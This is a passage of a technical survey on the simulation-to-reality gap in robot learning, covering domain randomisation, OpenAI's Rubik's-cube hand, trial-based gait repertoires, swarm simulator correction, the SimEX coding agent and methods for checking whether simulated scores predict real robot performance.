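Learned simulators seem to have narrowed the gap for particular tasks. They learn what the world looks like from recordings, which should reduce the perception gap. They can also learn how towels and poured liquids behave without anyone writing equations, and engineers can improve them by adding recordings. The real-robot gains in *Achieve What You Imagined* are the best evidence, because a policy can't lift a real cup off a table by exploiting a video model's errors.

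TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) argues that physically unreliable worlds can't be trusted to train agents for the real one, citing Genie 3, whose people sometimes appear to walk backwards. As a general rule this is too strict, since hand-written simulators are unreliable too, and policies trained in both kinds have worked on real robots. Errors in how people walk in the background may not affect a robot that is learning to grip a cup.

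The objection is stronger when the search also chooses the environments. In the successful robot experiments, people had picked and demonstrated the tasks, so practice began close to the recorded data. Genie can produce a flooded staircase that nobody has filmed, but its physics there is an extrapolation, and what agents learn in its worlds has not yet been demonstrated on a physical machine. Engineers also have fewer ways to investigate failures. When the silicone cubes crawled backwards, Kriegman and colleagues could suspect the friction rule and try other settings. Genie has no friction rule to inspect, because a neural network generates its worlds, and that network may not correctly capture how slippery wet stone is.

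For open-ended search, learned simulators have mostly changed where the simulation-to-reality gap occurs. Hand-written simulators limit which environments a search can reach, and their errors come from simplifications that engineers know they made. Learned simulators remove much of that limit, but they are least accurate in the unfamiliar environments that the search would explore.

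## Varying the simulator during training

Engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training a policy on many versions of an imperfect simulator instead of trying to build a single correct one. At the start of each attempt, the program draws new values for settings such as floor friction, the weight of the robot's limbs, the delay before its motors respond or the lighting. A policy that depends on one exact value does badly on most draws, so training favours policies that work across the whole range.

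Let ξ be one complete set of values, ν the distribution it comes from, and J_ξ(π) the expected return of policy π in the simulator with those values. Domain randomisation looks for

π_DR = arg max_π E_{ξ∼ν} [ J_ξ(π) ]

The method searches for the policy with the highest average return across all versions of the simulator, weighted by how often each version comes up. This objective doesn't include the real world, so the method works only if the variation happens to prepare the policy for real conditions.

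### From noisy sensors to random colours

Roboticists used simulated noise for this purpose in the 1990s. Jakobi's group at Sussex found in 1995 that evolved controllers transferred best when the simulated robot's sensors and motors were about as noisy as the real ones. In 1997 Jakobi proposed varying, from trial to trial, every simulated feature that had no firm basis in reality, so that evolved controllers couldn't rely on those features.

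Noise that changes at every time step tends to average out. If a value is instead varied between attempts and held fixed within each one, the policy effectively controls a slightly different robot in each attempt. Modern systems often use both kinds of variation.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to camera images. They trained a network to locate a geometric object on a table from a single picture, using hundreds of thousands of simulated scenes with random, deliberately unrealistic colours and patterns. They also varied the lights, shifted the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. They hoped that, with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like one more variation. On 480 real webcam images, the network was off by about 1.5 centimetres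 on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained networks with and without randomisation to estimate the cube's orientation from three cameras. Without randomisation, the error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Randomisation raised the error on simulated images to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real ones to 7.8 degrees.

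### Automatic domain randomisation

Somebody has to choose the ranges. In an earlier project, in which the same robot hand turned a block, OpenAI's researchers set them by hand and spent months adjusting them between tests on the robot. For the cube they automated the choice:

1. Set every parameter to a single value, based on measurements of the real robot where possible. Every range starts with a width of zero.
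2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at the upper or lower end of its range. Draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy in that simulator and record how well it does.
4. Once enough results have accumulated for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inwards.
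5. Between these tests, train the policy on simulators drawn from the full ranges.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although the real value is always close to 9.8. The cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams. Akkaya and colleagues also found that policies learned more slowly when trained on wide ranges from the beginning than when the ranges started narrow, and that the widest ranges slowed learning the most.

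Each test sets only one parameter to its limit, so the method rarely checks several extremes at once. A policy may handle a heavy cube or a slippery one and still drop a cube that is both.

Ecoffet and colleagues cite this project as an example of open-ended search applied to a concrete problem. They don't explain why, but the project clearly resembles POET in that both produce harder environments as the learner improves and neither has a fixed final environment. Akkaya and colleagues list POET as related work and describe their method as a first step towards "unbounded environmental complexity". Its open-endedness is much narrower, however, because the hand has only one task and the search can only widen the ranges of parameters that people chose beforehand. For example, it can make the cube heavier but can't replace it with a ball.

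### The Rubik's-cube hand

The robot was a human-like hand with five fingers. Ordinary software computed which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, nearly 70 times as much as the whole quadruped benchmark.

The researchers tested each policy ten times on the real hand. For convenience, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which takes the same moves in reverse. The full sequence had 43 steps, made up of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. A policy trained with manually set ranges never completed half.

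These rates are rough because there were only ten trials. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The hand was fairly reliable at individual steps despite the low rate for the full sequence, since a hand that succeeded at 96.3% of its steps would complete all 43 only about 20% of the time. The 60% and 20% rates were measured using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system also had to estimate those angles from the cameras, the rates fell to 20% and zero.

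The simpler task of turning a block gives a better comparison of the two ways of setting ranges. The score is the average number of consecutive successful turns, up to 50, across 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Training | Time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, early | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, middle | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
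| Automatic ranges, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | Longer, at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated tests used the manually set ranges, so they favoured the policy trained on those ranges. With the same training time, that policy did slightly better in simulation than the one trained on automatically set ranges, but far worse on the robot. Manually set ranges had worked in the earlier project, where people tuned them to a particular robot hand and a policy averaged 18.8 turns on it. When the researchers ran that policy again after modifying the hand, it averaged only 4.0.

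The researchers also interfered with the hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still perform several rotations and flips in each case, although training had included none of these disturbances. The researchers didn't measure how much worse it did than without them.

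When the hand turned the wrong face, it usually turned it back and carried on. Drops seemed more common early in a trial and after the hand had been stuck on one rotation for a while. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that at those moments the policy's memory held too little recent information about how the cube moves.

### How memory helps

The cube policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Without memory, a policy has to use the same compromise behavior in all conditions it can't tell apart, which can make it too cautious.

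Suppose a robot takes ten steps on a floor whose friction is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, with every value equally likely. A long step earns 10 points if the friction is at least 0.5, but otherwise the robot slips and loses 20. A short step always earns 6. A quarter of the floors are slippery, which gives these averages:

| Policy | Ordinary floor | Slippery floor | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
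| Always long steps | 100 | −200 | 25 |
| Always short steps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One short step to test the floor, then whichever is better | 96 | 60 | 87 |

Without memory, the robot learns to always take short steps. If the real floor has a friction of 0.7, it earns 60 points instead of a possible 100. If the training range were narrowed to between 0.48 and 0.8, the robot would learn to take long steps everywhere, but it would slip on one simulated floor in sixteen. A robot can score well on average and still fail disastrously on rare draws, just as a car trained on the wrong share of icy roads can learn to drive too fast.

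With memory, the robot can take a short step, sense how much its foot slides, and adjust. It learns this test without anyone programming it, because the test raises the average return.

OpenAI's hand shows signs of the same process. In 10,000 simulated trials, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds after the first flip, settling at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. They also trained a small network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the start of a trial but rose above 80% after a few seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

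Such learning takes time, and the robot must avoid failing in the meantime. Dropping the cube ends the trial, even if the policy would have learned how to hold it with another second of handling.

### Effects that no range covers

Randomisation varies only what the simulator represents. A robot might learn to carry cups of coffee in a simulator that treats each full cup as one solid object. Engineers can vary the mass from that of an empty cup to twice that of a real full one, and every simulated cup will still stop moving when the gripper stops. In a real cup, the coffee keeps moving, pushes against the side and spills. No choice of mass reproduces the spill, because the simulator has no liquid. Tobin and colleagues name fluids among the effects that simulators of the time left out.

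OpenAI had a similar problem with the hand itself. Two joints in each finger share a tendon, and in the old simulation they bent by roughly equal amounts. On the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends first. The researchers fixed this by adding simulated tendons and pulleys, and performance improved significantly. They also modeled motor delay and gear slack, which the physics engine lacked. To account for effects they had not modeled, they added disturbances from randomly generated neural networks. Training with these disturbances can make a policy more robust to unmodeled effects, but the disturbances may not resemble those on the real robot.

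Simulator exploitation can survive randomisation for the same reason. All the randomised versions run on the same program, so they share its bugs. Varying the friction removes the reward for a trick that works only at one particular friction. But if the simulator lets a foot sink into the floor between two collision checks, it may do so at every friction and weight.

### When randomisation is enough

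In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions that guarantee domain randomization does well without any real data. They measure a policy by its regret in the real environment, which is how far its return there falls short of the best possible.

Their argument assumes that there are M equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and that some policy falls short of the best possible return by at most C in every one of them. The policy that domain randomisation finds has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its total shortfall across all the simulators is at most M × C. Even if all of that shortfall occurs in the simulator that matches reality, the real shortfall is at most M × C.

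It remains to show that a policy with a small C exists. Chen and colleagues construct one that uses its memory to work out which simulator it is in, or to act well while it is still unsure. For an attempt of H steps, this gives a shortfall of at most the order of

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D limits how many steps, on average, it takes to get from any state to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as attempts get longer. Four times as many steps roughly double the bound on the total and halve it per step.

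This guarantee holds only if reality is among the simulators, which the coffee cup rules out, and if every mistake is reversible, because D is otherwise infinite. Chen and colleagues show that without reversibility the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The reversibility condition fails when a robot falls down a staircase or a robot hand drops its cube.

Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so the number of simulators is infinite. The main term of the bound then divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. If engineers double the width of ten independent ranges, that probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the term grows about a thousandfold. OpenAI's hand nevertheless did better in reality as its ranges widened. An upper bound can be very loose, and the wider ranges may also have covered effects that narrow ones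 missed.

### Choosing better ranges

Recordings from the real system can show which simulator settings are plausible. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study methods that choose the distribution of settings under which the recorded movements are most likely. They prove that this distribution narrows to the true settings as recordings accumulate. The proof again assumes that some setting of the simulator is exactly right and that the recordings are enough to identify it. If the simulator leaves something out, more data of the same kind could narrow the ranges without making them correct.

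A language model can also propose the ranges, which saves engineers a tedious job. In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model writes both the reward and the randomisation settings. The method first trains a policy and tests how far each physical parameter can change before that policy fails, then gives the results to the language model as a guide. This could suit open-ended search, where new kinds of environment would need new ranges, but the language model still chooses among parameters that the simulator already has.

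### Training on simulated and real data together

Mixing some real data into training gives the policy examples of effects that the simulator lacks. Most recent work of this kind trains policies to copy demonstrations, using the combined loss

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

Each L measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions. In practice, α is the probability that a training example comes from simulation.

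*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six real tasks, three with a robot arm in a kitchen and three with a humanoid at a table. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each kitchen task and 20 of each humanoid task. Software multiplied the simulated demonstrations by cutting them into segments and adapting the segments to new object positions. The simulated data improved real performance by an average of 38%, even though the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones.

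The results of later experiments are mostly consistent with this. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) compares all three kinds of training on a robot hand. *DEXTERA* (2026) adds 390 real demonstrations to 3,900 simulated ones, and *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) adds about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones. *Zero-HLM* (2026), which trains a humanoid to move around and handle objects, is the exception.

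| Experiment | Simulated data only | Real data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, five objects | 32.0% | 54.0% | 71.3% |
| *DEXTERA*, average | 29.2% | — | 61.9% |
| *Getting Out and Getting Back* | — | 52% | 86% |
| *Zero-HLM*, first task | Above 55% | — | 55% |

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, the simulated data helped most in conditions that the real demonstrations didn't cover. That is encouraging for open-ended search, which would produce many such conditions. The humanoid result suggests that real data doesn't always help, and the researchers suspect this is because simulated and real images still differ. But they ran only 20 trials per task, so small differences in their results mean little.

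A policy trained to copy demonstrations is also less likely to exploit the simulator, because its training doesn't reward a higher simulated score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reintroduces that score through reinforcement learning in the simulator, and keeps the real demonstrations in training to limit drift. Real success generally rose with simulated success, though the correlation was imperfect. In one *DEXTERA* comparison, after real demonstrations were added to the training data for closing a laptop, success on the robot rose from 65% to 80% while success in simulation fell from 80% to 46%.

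The main obstacle for open-ended search is the need for demonstrations. A person can record 20 demonstrations of pouring a ball into a bowl, but nobody has demonstrations of a task the search has just generated.

Successful transfer on one robot also does not guarantee it on another. *RESET* (2026) reports running the same fixed programs in simulation and on four real robots, a comparison that did not test randomisation. On the three robots with fixed bases, the real success rate was within six percentage points of the simulated rate. On the Unitree G1, a humanoid, the real rate was 33%, compared with 84% in simulation.

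## Using physical trials to guide and correct the search

Randomisation trains a policy on many versions of the simulator without checking which of them matches reality. That check requires physical trials. Only a few trials are practical during a search, but even ten can reveal a lot about where the simulator is wrong. Engineers can use the results to guide the search, choose among the behaviours it has found, or correct the simulator.

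### Predicting which gaits will transfer

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed a way to steer the search called the transferability approach. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) explain it in *Crossing the Reality Gap* with a small four-legged robot whose eight motors swing back and forth in a fixed rhythm. Two numbers define a gait, and its score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

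The researchers first evolved gaits in simulation only. Over ten runs, the best gait from each run covered an average of 1.29 metres in the simulator and 0.41 metres in reality. The real distances had a standard deviation of about 0.43 metres, so some of these gaits must have transferred far better than others.

Mouret and colleagues had only two numbers to vary, so they could map almost the whole search space. They ran 5,500 gaits on the robot, about 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important peak. Just one of the simulated peaks overlapped with it, and a search that climbed any of the others would end with a gait that worked only in the simulator. They attribute the mismatch to slipping feet and unstable gaits, in which small errors grow. But many gaits covered more than 0.9 metres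 both in the simulator and on the robot, so the simulator was accurate enough in part of the space.

The transferability approach tries to keep the search in that part without mapping everything first:

1. Run a gait on the robot and measure how far its path departs from the simulated path.
2. Fit a model that predicts this mismatch for untested gaits. Its inputs are the distance, average body height and final heading of each gait in simulation.
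3. Continue the search in simulation, favouring gaits that combine a long distance with a small predicted mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot, and refit the model.
5. After 200 generations, choose the gait that covers the most distance among those whose predicted mismatch is acceptable.

The resulting gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports 11 physical tests. The search reduced the simulated distance by 8% and more than doubled the real distance.

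Other uses of a similar number of trials did worse. Evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests gave shorter real distances, and so did adjusting the best simulated gait in ten steps on the robot. The researchers also used physical tests to predict real distance instead of mismatch, but this was not significantly better than evolving gaits on the robot. They argue that mismatch is easier to learn because a simple limit on body height can exclude gaits that leap unrealistically off the ground, whereas predicting real distances from a handful of tests amounts to building a new simulator.

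The model itself is very simple. It predicts the mismatch of a new gait as a weighted average of the measured ones:

m = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mismatch of tested gait i, and the weight wᵢ decreases as that gait differs more from the new one. A common choice is 1 divided by the squared difference. Suppose a crawling gait was off by 5 centimetres and a leaping gait by 90. For a new gait 1 unit from the crawl and 3 from the leap, the model predicts a mismatch of 13.5 centimetres. For a gait 30 units from the crawl and 31 from the leap, it predicts about 46 centimetres, close to the plain average of the two tests. This second prediction is little more than a guess because neither test is relevant to the new gait, but the formula doesn't measure that uncertainty.

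The approach also misses good solutions that the simulator underrates. The flapping wing with the highest real lift in Rosser's experiment had the lowest simulated lift, so this kind of search would have rejected it for both its low score and the large gap between its simulated and real lift. On the quadruped, the best possible gait covered about 1.5 metres in reality, and the method's gait covered roughly three quarters of that.

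### Repertoires of gaits

Cully and Mouret combined the transferability approach with a search for novelty. They wanted a six-legged robot to walk in every direction, so they rewarded gaits that took it somewhere new. Because a novelty search can also reward simulator errors, their algorithm also ranks each gait's predicted transferability against that of gaits that end nearby. With a few dozen short physical tests, it produced several hundred gaits that together let the robot reach every point within its range.

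A collection like this is called a behaviour repertoire. It is also useful when the robot changes after the search has finished, as with Mouret's damaged six-legged robot. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes Intelligent Trial and Error, the method behind such recoveries.

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define a gait. Cully and colleagues sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six legs touches the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, types of gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites starts with random gaits, simulates them, and keeps the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters a copy, and simulates the copy. It keeps the copy if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored gait of that type. After 40 million repetitions, which took about two weeks on one computer, the collection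 held roughly 13,000 gaits.

When the robot's performance drops, it tries a promising gait and measures the speed. A statistical model then uses the simulator's error on that gait to correct the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the corrected prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, x₁) · [ measured speed of x₁ − P(x₁) ]

P is the simulated speed, x₁ is the gait the robot tried, and k measures how alike the two gaits are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.40 metres a second for the first gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. This one trial also lowers the estimates for similar gaits. The estimate for a gait with k = 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.38 drops to 0.14. The estimate for an unrelated gait stays at its simulated speed of 0.30, so the robot tries that one next.

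The robot stops testing gaits when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. For example, if the second gait reaches 0.28 and no remaining prediction is above 0.30, the robot keeps that gait because its speed exceeds the threshold of 0.27.

The researchers ran 40 adaptations in each of six conditions. These are the median speeds in metres per second:

| Condition | Standard hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
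|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, adaptation took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 16 trials were enough in about 95% of cases. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline here because it was not designed for a damaged robot. After adapting, the damaged robot reached between 53% and 75% of the speed of the undamaged robot's adapted gait. The method also worked on a robot arm for 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds.

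Variety is a source of risk in simulation, but here it provided alternatives, because some of the stored gaits happened to rely little on the broken leg. Variety helps more when the gaits fail for different reasons. If each gait had an independent 20% chance of working on the damaged robot, eight trials would find a working one 83% of the time, compared with 20% if the gaits were near-copies that succeeded or failed together. An error that affects every gait, such as a floor far more slippery than the simulated one, would also make the trials less independent.

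The six-legged robot recovers by running whole trials and comparing the results, whereas OpenAI's cube-turning hand uses its memory to adjust in the middle of an attempt. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) removes the need to return the robot to the start between trials. The robot uses its repertoire to plan a path to its goal, and replans as it learns how the damage affects each movement. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a repertoire that the robot learns on its own hardware, with a learned world model in place of a hand-written simulator.

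### Revising the simulator for a robot swarm

Physical measurements can also improve the simulator before the search begins. In *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) looked for every collective behaviour that eight cheap wheeled robots could produce. Each robot can detect only whether another robot is straight ahead. Its controller consists of four numbers, which are the forward and turning speeds for when it detects another robot and for when it doesn't.

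The researchers first tried known controllers on the real robots and noted what went wrong. They then fixed either the simulator or the robots, whichever was easier. The infrared sensor missed half of the robots at 25 centimetres, so they installed a laser sensor with a range of two metres. Collisions jammed the wheels, so they added bumpers. The sensors also missed other robots at high speed, so they lowered the simulated top speed from 20 to 9 centimetres a second. Finally, they crashed robots into each other and into walls, and adjusted the simulator's friction until its collisions looked right.

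A novelty search then explored the controllers, comparing behaviours through videos of the simulated swarm. It ran six times, using two measures of how much behaviours differ, and each run returned ten controllers. Half of the 60 produced a recognisable collective behaviour, such as gathering, spreading out or circling in a chain. Of these 30, the real swarm reproduced 20 on the first try and 27 within three tries.

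Mattson and colleagues also ran three searches in the original simulator, without most of the corrections. These returned 18 recognisable behaviours, of which 4 worked on the real swarm at the first attempt and 5 worked within three attempts. The searches found two new kinds of behaviour, in which the robots slid along the walls or swirled around a common centre. Neither worked on the real swarm, because both relied on robots slipping past walls or each other without friction.

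These two behaviours are physical evidence that a novelty search can collect simulator errors as if they were discoveries. They don't show that novelty rewards make the problem worse, since the researchers ran no directed search for comparison. The 90% success rate also calls for some caution, because the two sets of controllers came from different mixes of search methods, and a trial counted as a success if the swarm's overall pattern looked right, even if individual robots strayed from their simulated paths.

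Slower robots and better sensors accounted for part of the difference. Engineers can narrow the reality gap by changing the robot as well as the simulator. If a simulator can't represent an unreliable sensor, replacing the sensor may be easier than modelling its faults.

### SimEX: a coding agent with a simulator

In the swarm experiment, people decided what to measure and how to change the simulator. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave most of this work to a coding agent. Some of the same researchers developed SLAC, which also relies on a rough simulator. SimEX produces a toolbox of code for perception and movement, with notes on how to use it and where it fails. When a person asks for a task, a language model reads the toolbox and writes a program for the robot.

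The coding agent first builds a simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph, a description and a library of 3D objects. It then practises there without a fixed goal. In each cycle it invents 24 to 32 variations of tasks and objects, writes a success test for each, and looks for a pattern in the failures. It picks one weakness, creates about ten tasks that expose it, and uses them to improve the toolbox while rechecking some older tasks. Four copies run in parallel and can share ideas but not code. Of all the methods here that were run on a physical robot, this is the closest to POET's open-ended search.

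The second stage uses five trials on the real robot. After each one, the agent does the following:

1. It replays the same program in the simulator and edits the simulator until the replay matches what mattered in the real trial.
2. It writes down several possible explanations for any failure and builds four candidate repairs.
3. It tests the repairs in the corrected simulator, both on the failed trial and on new scenes.
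4. It chooses a repair, or keeps the old toolbox, for the next real trial.

Hu and colleagues tested the result on a two-armed robot that had to put four plates into a tub, fold a towel in half, and scan and store two objects with barcodes. The five trials for each task took about ten minutes. They also ran a larger comparison on seven barcode tasks, using a second, independently written simulator in place of the real world. Claude Fable 5.1 was the coding agent in these comparisons.

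| Method | Barcode tasks, second simulator | Three tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Program written without practice | 1% | 0 of 30 |
| Practice in simulation only | 1% | 2 of 30 |
| Real or stand-in trials only | 0% | 3 of 30 |
| SimEX without open-ended practice | 24% | — |
| SimEX without simulated checks between trials | 58% | — |
| Full SimEX | 85% | 26 of 30 |

The tools the agent gained from open-ended practice in simulation almost never transferred directly, but a few physical trials could repair them. Removing this practice lowered performance more than removing the simulated checks did. With three other language models, the full method scored between 67% and 82% on the barcode tasks.

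On the real robot, SimEX succeeded in all ten attempts with the plates and in eight of ten on each of the other tasks. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 44% to 97%, but even 44% is far above the other methods' results. Hu and colleagues had to rebuild some of the competing methods to fit their own set-up and the limit of five trials, which disadvantages methods designed for long series of physical experiments. All the real tests used one model of robot, and a person reset the scene after every trial.

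The agent also judges for itself whether the simulator matches a real trial. If a plate slips, the agent could reproduce the slip in simulation by reducing friction or weakening the grip, and both replays might look right. A repair based on the wrong explanation could pass its simulated tests and fail on the next real plate. Writing down several explanations reduces this risk, and the next physical trial may expose the mistake.

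### The cost of relying on trials

A physical trial transfers behaviour from simulation to reality, so it can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Some of these methods deliberately choose unfamiliar behaviour, which is a sensible way to gather information. The transferability approach tests the gait that differs most from the others, and Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus for uncertainty when choosing trials. But in a typical recovery, the six-legged robot tried about seven inadequate gaits before it found a good one. That many failures would be unacceptable from a heavy machine working near people. Screening in a simulator can filter out some dangerous trials, but only if the simulator represents the danger.

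For open-ended search, the bigger difficulty is that predictions are least reliable for the most novel behaviour. In Cully's formula, k is close to zero for a gait unlike anything the robot has tried, so the prediction is almost the same as the uncorrected simulator's. The method does record high uncertainty for such gaits. An engineer could have the search avoid them, but it would then stay close to what the robot has already done. The engineer could instead keep testing on the robot as the search finds new kinds of gait.

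Cully's robot needed only a handful of trials because its search had ended and its repertoire was fixed. A search that never stops would keep needing new trials. At SimEX's ten minutes per task, a system that invented 100 new tasks a day would need almost 17 hours of robot time a day, plus somebody to build and reset the scenes. Some corrections would carry over between tasks and reduce the total, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure by how much. Engineers could also test only a sample of the tasks and rely on predictions for the rest.

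## Testing for the gap before deployment

An engineer who wants to use a simulator to predict how untested policies will perform should first check its predictions for policies that have run on a robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* for Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to find their way through scanned buildings. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine agents then made the same trips in the scans and in the room, where they controlled a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot. The 405 real trips took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

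The researchers compared the two sets of scores using the Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is agent i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all agents. If r is close to 1, agents that do better in the simulator also do better on the robot. If r is close to 0, a better score in simulation does not predict a better score in reality.

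With the settings of a public 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents reached their goals almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short paths, had a correlation of 0.603. By that score, nine of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in opposite orders in simulation and reality.

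### Agents that slid along walls

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping, which is common in simulators and games because it makes steering smoother for people. The agents learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. *Out of the Box* (2021), a separate study with a LoCoBot, also reports that agents trained in Habitat tend to get stuck when they try to slide. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its two ends, even when that line went through a wall, so a path could count as shorter than any route a robot could take.

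Kadian and colleagues then tested the same nine agents in 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the agents' movements. The version without sliding or noise matched reality best. It raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the path score, and reduced the number of swapped pairs from nine to five.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same agents and room both to choose the best version and to report its results. The sample of nine agents is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.844 is wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97.

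The exploit seems to have distorted the comparison more than it harmed the agents, at least in this room. The three agents trained with sliding averaged a real path score of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six trained without it, although the two groups also trained with different amounts of noise. In Habitat's scans of furnished homes and offices, turning sliding off lowered the first group's average from 0.61 to 0.34 and the second group's from 0.63 to 0.46. Dependence on sliding may therefore do little damage in a simple test room but much more in a cluttered building.

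### Rebuilding real scenes to rank policies

Researchers now use similar comparisons for robot arms. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a real scene into a realistic 3D copy and uses a physics engine to simulate contact. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Across six pairs of real and rebuilt scenes, the correlation between policies' real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. By contrast, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-made scenes, although some did well on the real robot and others did badly.

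Even with realistic images, the simulator could not rank the policies accurately until Jain and colleagues briefly trained each policy on simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Too much of this training lowered the correlation between simulated and real performance.

Several later systems report similar or higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with RoboArena, a benchmark that runs policies on real robots. *WorldComposer* (2026) and *DREAM* (2026) also build simulated counterparts of real scenes, while *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a video model as the simulator. *X2Real* (2026), a report from the company X Square Robot, compares one policy's results across tasks, so it doesn't rank policies.

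| System | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Six rebuilt scenes | 0.90 on average |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four policies on three tasks | 0.91 |
| *DREAM* | Three policies on each of two tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *RoboWorld* | Eight policies | 0.989 |
| *X2Real* | One policy on eight tasks | 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |

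Some of these figures are based on very little data. A random ordering of three policies is right one time in six, so a near-perfect correlation over three policies is weak evidence. *MolmoSpaces* has fewer real trials for opening and closing objects than for picking them up, so its correlations for opening and closing are less certain. Jain and colleagues warn that simulators still model soft objects and complex contact poorly, and that their system doesn't replace real tests.

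A high correlation doesn't imply a small performance gap either. If three policies succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1 even though each policy loses 40 percentage points. In *DREAM*, simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. That is harmless for picking the best policy, but it is a problem for predicting how often the robot will fail. An average over tasks can also hide a large error on one of them. The *X2Real* policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts at one task and in none of the simulated ones.

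Simulated rankings can still save a lot of robot time. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) evaluates policies throughout training. On a task of packing a soft toy, one policy's success peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot. An engineer with time to test only one version on the robot could have used the simulator to choose it.

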